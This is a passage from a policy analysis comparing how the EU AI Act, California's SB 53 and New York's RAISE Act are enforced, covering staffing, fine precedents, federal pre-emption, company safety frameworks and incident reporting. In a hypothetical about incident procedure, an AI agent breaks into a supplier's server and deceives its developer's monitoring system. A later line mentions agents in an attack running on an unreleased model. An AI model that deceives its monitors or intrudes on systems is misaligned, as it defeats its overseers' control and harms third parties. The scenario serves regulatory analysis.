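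New York has so far only prepared for enforcement. DIGIT, the office that will receive developers' reports, made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a unit for AI. Without a specialist unit, DIGIT's referrals would go to lawyers who also handle cases involving landlords, banks and charities.

### Staff, money and technical skill

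The AI Office has many more people than either state has assigned to frontier AI, but reports of the number differ. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The New Indian Express reported about 125 staff for the whole office in the autumn. The difference may come from counting vacant posts or contractors. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

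A few days later the Commission announced that it would add 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). If all of them work on models, the number of safety staff will nearly double. In a report that Christoph cites, the think tank Pour Demain calls the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice as many as the office would have with the additional staff.

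Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has also told AFP that staffing is nowhere near enough for the risks. He wants the office to have political backing and operational independence as well as technical staff. More staff would only partly help if commissioners could still hold back a case for political reasons.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
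| People working on frontier AI | About 40 before August 2026; 38 more announced | No public figure | DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, plus an AI unit under the attorney general |
| Who pays | The EU budget | The state budget | Large developers pay DIGIT's costs; the state budget pays for the attorney general |
| Technical help | Scientific panel of 60 experts; outside evaluators | Experts hired for a case | Experts hired for a case |

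New York's DIGIT does not depend entirely on the state's finances. The EU charges large online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act (DSA), but neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 includes such a fee.

The EU is clearly ahead on technical skill. Its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and people who test frontier models for a living. The experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most have academic jobs, so they cannot replace full-time investigators. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission is building its own secure test environments.

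The Commission can use its test environments only if it has access to the models. In May 2026, before its powers applied, it depended on providers to offer access voluntarily. OpenAI volunteered access to a cybersecurity model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand access from a provider, but American export controls could still delay it. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos after the American government issued export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. A provider that refused a European demand for access because of an American export ban would have a strong argument that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent.

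The attorneys general of California and New York each employ hundreds of lawyers and regularly bring large cases against technology companies. A lawsuit over deceptive safety claims depends more on internal emails and good cross-examination than on technical testing. A lawsuit over whether safeguards were "appropriate" also needs technical testing, so the states would have to hire outside experts.

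### How long first penalties took under earlier laws

Two recent EU technology laws give a rough idea of the Commission's pace. The DSA, which among other things makes large platforms assess and reduce risks to society, began to bind the largest of them in late August 2023. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bans specific anti-competitive practices by the biggest "gatekeeper" companies, began to bind the first of them in March 2024.

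| Law | First powers over the largest companies | First fine | Time taken | Same pace under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | 7 March 2024 | 23 April 2025: Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million | 13 months | September 2027 |
| DSA | Late August 2023 | 5 December 2025: X €120 million | 27 months | November 2028 |

The DSA is probably the better guide, because its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks resemble those of Article 55. But the Commission fined X for the misleading design of its blue checkmark, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data, not for breaching those duties. The investigation, opened in December 2023, also covered illegal content, but the Commission left that part for later. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, it could take years longer to fine a company for weak safeguards than for weak documentation.

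The Commission may act faster on frontier AI because there are few systemic-risk providers and the summer's incidents have put it under pressure that it did not face in the checkmarks case. But its officials have never evaluated a frontier model for a case that must hold up in court.

The DMA fines were also far below the cap of 10% of worldwide turnover. Apple and Meta each paid roughly 0.14% of a year's turnover. The same share of Larkfield's turnover is $28 million, the middle figure in the first table. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the cap, Larkfield would pay only about $8 million, because the AI Act's cap is lower. Later fines have been somewhat larger. etailment reports that the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the DMA in July 2026. That is still less than 0.3% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

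California's consumer privacy law offers a comparison for SB 53. The Attorney General could enforce it from July 2020, and the first public settlement came about two years later, when the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The food delivery company DoorDash paid $375,000 in 2024, and the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million in 2025. Disney's $2.75 million settlement in February 2026 was the largest until then. The law caps penalties at a few thousand dollars per violation but covers millions of consumers, so the settlements could in theory have been much larger.

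These companies settled, so the amounts they paid reflect what both sides would save by avoiding a trial. Settlements also usually include promises about future conduct, which may be worth more to the state than the money. Based on this record, a first settlement under SB 53 might come in 2028 and cost a developer one or two million dollars. Bonta has obtained much more under general consumer law, including $93 million from Google in 2023 over its handling of location data. That gives him another reason to use SB 53 as a supporting claim at most.

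### American pressure on EU fines

Almost every developer the Commission might fine is American, and the American government objects to such fines. In February 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules that burden American companies. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. The same month, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

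American critics complain that Europe writes rules that mostly affect American companies and then collects the fines, which works like a tariff. The EU answers that its rules apply to everyone who does business in its market. Both have a point. Most of the DMA's gatekeepers are American, but they also include the Dutch company Booking and China's ByteDance. Under the AI Act, the imbalance reflects who builds the most capable models, and France's Mistral AI has the same duties if its models qualify.

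The pressure has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. It fined Google in July 2026, and AP counted billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in a single week that month. But an anonymous EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American AI companies, because Europe depends on American technology. One official's remark is weak evidence of a policy, but it fits what the Commission has done so far. A request for information carries almost no political risk in Washington, while an order to withdraw OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model would upset European customers as well as the White House.

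If trade pressure has an effect, it will therefore probably be on the size and timing of penalties and on the Commission's willingness to restrict a model. Outsiders will find this hard to prove, because a modest fine could also reflect a minor breach, and officials are unlikely to record that they reduced a fine to avoid a tariff.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The Commission now hopes for more support in Congress for international AI rules. This may help with diplomacy, but the president still has most of the power over tariffs and export controls.

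### The federal effort to override state AI laws

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at a single national policy for AI. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers too burdensome. He also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked for a bill that Congress could pass to override them. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026.

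Only Congress, or a federal agency acting under powers Congress has given it, can override a state law. An executive order cannot do so by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law is already invalid. No such suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have become public.

It could argue that the laws burden trade between states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers* (2023), when it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm is. SB 53 similarly affects companies outside California without treating them worse than local ones.

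Free speech is the more promising ground for a legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because this compelled them to speak on controversial matters. A developer could make the same argument against a law that requires it to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would reply that SB 53 asks for facts about a product's testing and safeguards, which states have long required companies to disclose. That reply is strong for test results but weaker where a framework must explain which risks the company considers acceptable.

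Congress has so far failed to agree on pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, and in December an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed. The White House published recommendations for a federal law in March 2026. New York opened its registration portal that November, assuming the RAISE Act would take effect on time.

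Supporters of pre-emption say that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive, especially for small companies, and would slow American developers in their competition with China. They also object that California and New York are in effect making policy for the whole country. Opponents answer that Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, so overriding the state laws would leave developers with no binding duties of this kind. The cost argument is weak for the California and New York laws, which exempt small companies from most duties and closely resemble each other. The objection about national policy is harder to dismiss, because a developer cannot easily release a different model in each state.

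The change of majority makes Congress less likely to pre-empt state laws without replacing them. Republicans hold both chambers until the new Congress meets in January 2027, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. After that, Democrats could agree to override state laws in return for national duties and a federal enforcer, though Trump could veto a bill he considered too strict. A federal law might set heavier or lighter penalties than the states can impose.

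The uncertainty gives both attorneys general a reason to prefer their older laws. A case under SB 53 or the RAISE Act could take years, and Congress might remove its legal basis before it ends. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would largely have exempted laws that treat AI companies like any other business, such as those against deceptive practices. If a future bill contained a similar exception, California's suit against OpenAI would have a good chance of surviving.

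## Whether unequal enforcement brings company practice together or drives it apart

Company practice is aligned when a company behaves the same way wherever it operates, or when rival companies behave alike. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now impose closely aligned duties, but practice can still differ from what the laws require. A company could ignore the same duty in both states, or follow an EU rule in states that never adopted it.

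The risks that OpenAI and Anthropic list in their legal compliance documents have become more similar. Both companies also keep a voluntary safety policy outside those documents, where it is harder to enforce. There is little evidence that penalties caused either development.

### How New York's text came to match California's

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53, but the March 2026 amendments replaced much of its text with California's wording. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, found that the final act directly copies SB 53 in many places, including the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and foundation model, and most of the legislative findings. They think Governor Hochul probably preferred California's wording because it was less likely to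 provoke the industry.

Some differences remain. Pozza, Scott and White of the law firm Wiley Rein call several provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a "marked departure" from California's law. The texts could also diverge again without new legislation, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements by making rules and California's OES cannot.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026, including six state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. They set out largely the same steps for developers, who should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks and reduce them. They differ in scope, with the EU covering more models, more kinds of risk and more kinds of harm than any state.

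CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic similarly said, when it endorsed SB 53, that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Penalties therefore cannot account for all of the similarity in company practice today, since companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them and lawmakers largely copied what companies were already doing.

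### One framework for all three laws, or several?

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) compared developers' safety frameworks with the EU Code. It listed one framework each for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each added a second document written for regulators.

| Company | Document for regulators | Voluntary policy | Where they differ |
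|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), for California and the EU | Preparedness Framework | The regulatory document covers more risks; the voluntary policy ties safeguards more closely to capability levels |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025), for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" | Responsible Scaling Policy | The regulatory document covers cyberattacks and manipulation; the voluntary policy has thresholds for automated AI research |
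| Google, Meta and xAI, as of November 2025 | None listed | One framework each | – |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its frontier AI framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework in the EU. The introduction does not mention New York, whose law was seven months from taking effect when OpenAI published the document.

OpenAI combines elements of the EU and California rules. Its definition of severe harm includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers and the state laws do not. But OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as "exploratory". It does not yet estimate how severe and probable that risk is, as it does for the others, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing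 beforehand.

*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still treats as its foundation, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than California's. The regulatory document is stricter in this respect.

The voluntary policy is more specific about safeguards than the regulatory document. It requires them before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. The regulatory document sorts models into three tiers, but the tables that define the tiers do not attach specific safeguards to them. Elsewhere it commits the company to "appropriate" mitigations and to not releasing a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The Midas Project's latest complaint against OpenAI arose from this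 difference between the two documents.

Anthropic had already separated its compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said at the time that the policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond legal requirements or otherwise differ from them.

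The December announcement did not mention harmful manipulation among the risks covered, but by July 2026 Anthropic was listing it. The company may have added it because the Commission's powers were about to begin, or it may already have covered the risk when the announcement left it out. OpenAI and Anthropic now both include this risk in their compliance documents, though only the EU requires them to consider it.

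The evidence on Google, Meta and xAI is weaker because the Future of Life Institute's comparison was made before SB 53 took effect. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company said only that it would "aim" to share information with governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. In June 2026 Samadi still described a similar policy of selective disclosure, although SB 53 by then required every frontier developer to report incidents.

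OpenAI and Anthropic have separated their legal obligations from their voluntary commitments, rather than publishing a different framework for each regulator.

### Does the strictest enforcer set the practice?

The case for expecting practice to come together starts from the EU's larger penalties:

1. The three laws bind many of the same companies.
2. Running one safety process costs less than running three.
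3. The EU's penalties are large enough to be worth avoiding.
4. Companies will therefore build their process to the EU standard and use it everywhere.

The law professor Anu Bradford calls this pattern in other industries the "Brussels effect". The Code's safety chapter was a natural candidate for it. The experts who led the drafting call the chapter a possible "starting point for global standards" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the chapter when it wrote a sample safety framework for developers.

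The EU and the two states mostly cover the same models, although the EU's lower computing threshold brings in some that the states leave out. Testing a frontier model is expensive and the results are the same in every jurisdiction, so a company has good reason to test only once. But writing another document is cheap, so the company can use a single set of tests and still tell each regulator only what that regulator asks for.

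The premise about penalties depends on whether the Commission uses its powers, and it has not yet fined a model provider. But companies may respond before any fine. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He also expects other providers to have a reason to sign the Code because the Commission will place more trust in signatories. Meta has not signed despite that incentive, and may prefer answering more of the Commission's questions to taking on more commitments.

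A company can also avoid EU rules for a while by releasing its models there later. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though that dispute was mainly about data protection.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer with a turnover of $20 billion, earns a quarter of it in the EU, and a new model would raise its EU sales by 5%. Delaying the EU release by two months would cost it about $42 million in sales. Larkfield could afford that for one model, especially if it released the model elsewhere before a competitor did. But the delay would mostly postpone the extra work, because Larkfield would still have to meet the EU's duties when it released the model there. To avoid the work, it would have to give up the additional EU sales for good.

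The argument is therefore fairly convincing for tests and safeguards on models that companies sell in Europe, but much weaker for models they use only internally. California and New York expressly cover internal use, but the EU's authority over unreleased models is in dispute, so the EU, the strictest enforcer, may have the least authority over them.

### Do low state penalties drive practice apart?

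The opposite argument is that some companies will treat a small penalty as a business expense. California's cap of $1 million is less than a large developer can gain from releasing a model a week early. A company that cares only about money will then follow the EU's rules but break the states' rules and pay the fines, while competitors that care more about their reputation comply everywhere.

This argument works for expensive duties but not for cheap ones. Suppose it costs Larkfield $50,000 to write a quarterly summary of risks from internal use. A 5% chance of a $1 million penalty is enough to cancel the expected savings from skipping the summary. But even a certain $1 million penalty may not stop Larkfield from skipping a promised outside review that would delay a release. So low penalty caps should lead companies to file their paperwork on time but skimp on the expensive commitments described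 in it.

Supporters of the state laws can reply that a violation can bring bad publicity as well as an official penalty, and that bad publicity matters to a company selling its models to banks and governments. The threat of publicity works best against violations that anyone can see, such as a missing framework. It does little to deter misleading summaries of internal risks, because those summaries are confidential.

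A company that breaks a promise can't be sure that it will pay only $1 million, because it could also face other lawsuits. California's Attorney General is asking for changes to OpenAI's operations under general law, and an injured person could use a broken framework as evidence of negligence. However, these lawsuits usually depend on public deception, an injury or some other problem beyond the broken promise, so they would be much less useful against a skipped review that caused no harm.

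New York's higher cap for later violations makes only a small difference. If Larkfield skipped four quarterly summaries, New York's attorney general could seek up to $10 million, compared with $4 million in California, but $10 million is only 0.05% of Larkfield's turnover.

How closely New York reviews companies' filings may matter more than its higher penalties. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither California's law nor New York's explains how officials should analyse incident reports or summaries of internal risks. New York has since set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers. If the centre's experts publicly criticise a weak framework, the company may improve it without a lawsuit.

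New York's choice of regulator could also help. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, and suggests that it may seek a similar role in AI. The department would have to lead mainly through rules and reviews, because only the attorney general can seek the large penalties.

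From the start of 2027, Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits, which will also encourage companies to follow the same practices across jurisdictions. If a company has only one safety process, an auditor who finds a fault in it gives the company a reason to fix the fault everywhere.

### Do penalties for broken promises make companies promise less?

California and New York penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so promising outside review of every model carries a much greater risk of penalties than promising it "where appropriate". A careful lawyer will recommend the vaguer promise, and if every company takes that advice, company practices may converge on a lower standard than before.

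A penalty too small to change a company's conduct could still lead it to weaken its written promises. Rewording a document costs almost nothing, while delaying a release or paying for another round of tests can cost millions.

Supporters of these laws see the incentive differently. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments, and Anthropic said that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. Both laws also set a minimum by requiring a framework to address ten topics, and New York requires detail on each. A company that promises very little may look bad beside its rivals. In the EU, a vague framework does not reduce the provider's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

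Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The new version dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

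The timing fits the theory that penalties discourage promises, but the details fit it poorly. Anthropic had already named a different document as its compliance framework under SB 53, so breaking the pause pledge would not obviously have broken the framework that California enforces. The penalty therefore gave Anthropic little reason to remove the pledge. If SB 53 were the cause, one would expect the promises to weaken in the compliance framework.

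There are also better explanations. Semafor's headline points to competition. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and that the new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. That separation makes sense for a company that thinks it can't stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic has since said in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws are "no longer sufficient" and that governments need to do more, which is also what one would expect from a company that wants its rivals bound by the same rules.

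Not all changes to the policy weakened it. Anthropic added public safety goals and now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Samadi also records that a later version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, a stronger role in requesting outside reviews. However, some of these additions are only goals, which Anthropic could miss without breaking a promise.

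The rewrite therefore shows that a company loosened an important voluntary promise soon after SB 53 took effect, but not that SB 53 was the reason. Successive versions of the compliance frameworks, or developers just below the revenue threshold, would provide better evidence. If large developers made their wording vaguer and smaller ones did not, the penalty would be a more plausible cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic's decision to keep separate voluntary policies is better evidence for the theory, because both companies chose which promises to put in the document that California can enforce. It still isn't proof, because the companies also have innocent reasons for keeping the policies separate. A regulatory document has to follow legal definitions, while researchers may want to revise their own policy whenever they learn something. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework uses different definitions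 partly for this reason.

A company can also face enforcement over a separate, voluntary policy. If it says publicly that it follows the policy but does not, a prosecutor could call that statement misleading. California's complaint against OpenAI relies on a similar idea.

### One incident procedure for three laws

Suppose Larkfield wants a single procedure for reporting incidents. At 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its staff find that an agent running on one of its released models has broken into a supplier's server and deceived Larkfield's monitoring system. Nobody is hurt, but the staff conclude that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the incident is probably reportable under all three laws.

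| Design choice | EU Code | California | New York | Larkfield's single rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts | Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved | Discovery of the incident | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Reasonable suspicion, from the EU |
| Deadline for this incident | Saturday 6 March | Tuesday 16 March | 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | 72 hours, from New York |
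| Reporting threshold | Includes a serious cybersecurity breach without injuries | Includes dangerous deception of the developer, but not a harmless breach | The same as California | The EU's threshold, plus deception from the states |
| What becomes public | At most a summary of the safety framework | The framework's account of how Larkfield handles incidents | The same, in detail | A detailed account, from New York |

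New York sets the deadline here, although its penalties are far smaller than the EU's. Larkfield would still need a faster process for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and imminent danger to life, which have shorter deadlines.

EU law mostly sets the threshold for what Larkfield must report. If the agent had broken into the server without deceiving anyone at the company, Larkfield might have had to tell only the AI Office. What Larkfield must publish comes from the state laws. Freshfields describes the AI Act as a prescriptive system built mainly around submissions to regulators, so EU enforcement could make Larkfield's private reports more thorough without telling the public much more.

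The result depends little on who imposes the largest penalty. A company that intends to obey all three laws has to meet the strictest rule on each point, however small the penalty for breaking it. The size of the penalty matters for a company willing to break some of the rules. Such a company might send its report on Saturday, in time for the EU, and risk a penalty of up to $1 million in New York for a first violation. But a short initial report takes so little work that this would rarely be worthwhile.

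Larkfield should be more careful about what it promises in public. Suppose its framework commits it to reporting every serious incident to all three authorities within 72 hours. If it reports to California on the fifth day, it meets California's 15-day deadline but breaks its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for that. Its lawyers would probably advise it to promise reports "within the required deadlines".

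OpenAI uses exactly this wording. Its framework describes one broad plan for detecting, investigating and fixing safety incidents. Staff then check whether each incident is reportable under the applicable laws. The framework also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the public cannot tell from the framework how quickly OpenAI will report an incident where the deadlines differ.

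Larkfield might also send every report to every authority to avoid arguments about definitions, but that would give New York and California information they had no right to demand. It is also unclear whether the states' public-records exemptions would protect a report about an event that did not meet the legal definition of an incident.

### What the enforcers can tell one another

If the authorities compared reports, Larkfield would find it harder to describe the same incident as serious to one and minor to another. This could make its practice more consistent across jurisdictions even if the penalties stayed unequal.

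Both states have some power to share incident reports. SB 53 lets OES and the Attorney General send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own agencies. New York's wording looks broader. According to Morrison Foerster, DIGIT can share incident reports with "other governmental entities", which could include an agency in another state. Pozza, Scott and White note that the same power covers summaries of internal risks. It is less clear whether either state could send a confidential report to the European Commission.

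Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if necessary and if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. No such arrangement with California or New York appears to be public. Without one, the Commission could discuss its methods and general concerns with American officials but could not simply forward Larkfield's Model Report.

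An enforcer can often get around these limits by asking the company for the document, provided it knows enough to ask. The Commission could use a request for information to demand a copy of Larkfield's report to DIGIT if it needed the report to judge whether Larkfield complied with EU law. California's Attorney General could subpoena the report Larkfield sent to Brussels. Confidentiality duties mainly bind the authorities, so Larkfield could not refuse just because another regulator already had the document.

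Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes a more regular exchange, in which states would share confidential frontier AI safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is a natural place to start because DIGIT is part of the state's financial regulator. Narayan is mainly concerned with risks that emerge before a model reaches the public. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, so officials without access to confidential reports might not learn about a similar model until something went wrong.

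The proposal could help states that have no frontier AI office, and a warning from New York might prompt California to ask for documents it would not otherwise have known about. But a state that received a report would still need its own law before it could act. Sharing reports more widely would also raise the risk of leaks, and companies might write less in them in response. Strict access rules would reduce both problems. It would probably be wise to share incident reports first, and to share the more sensitive summaries of internal risks only when another state had a specific reason to see them.

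Common reporting standards would make the shared information more useful. Christoph points to an international network that includes the EU and the United States and is developing shared approaches to evaluating models and documenting the results. In America, OES and DIGIT could each accept the same federal standard for incident reports, so a company could follow one set of reporting rules in both states. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on the "emerging consensus" in state laws. Such a framework would make the paperwork more uniform, but companies could still treat that paperwork differently if enforcement remained unequal.
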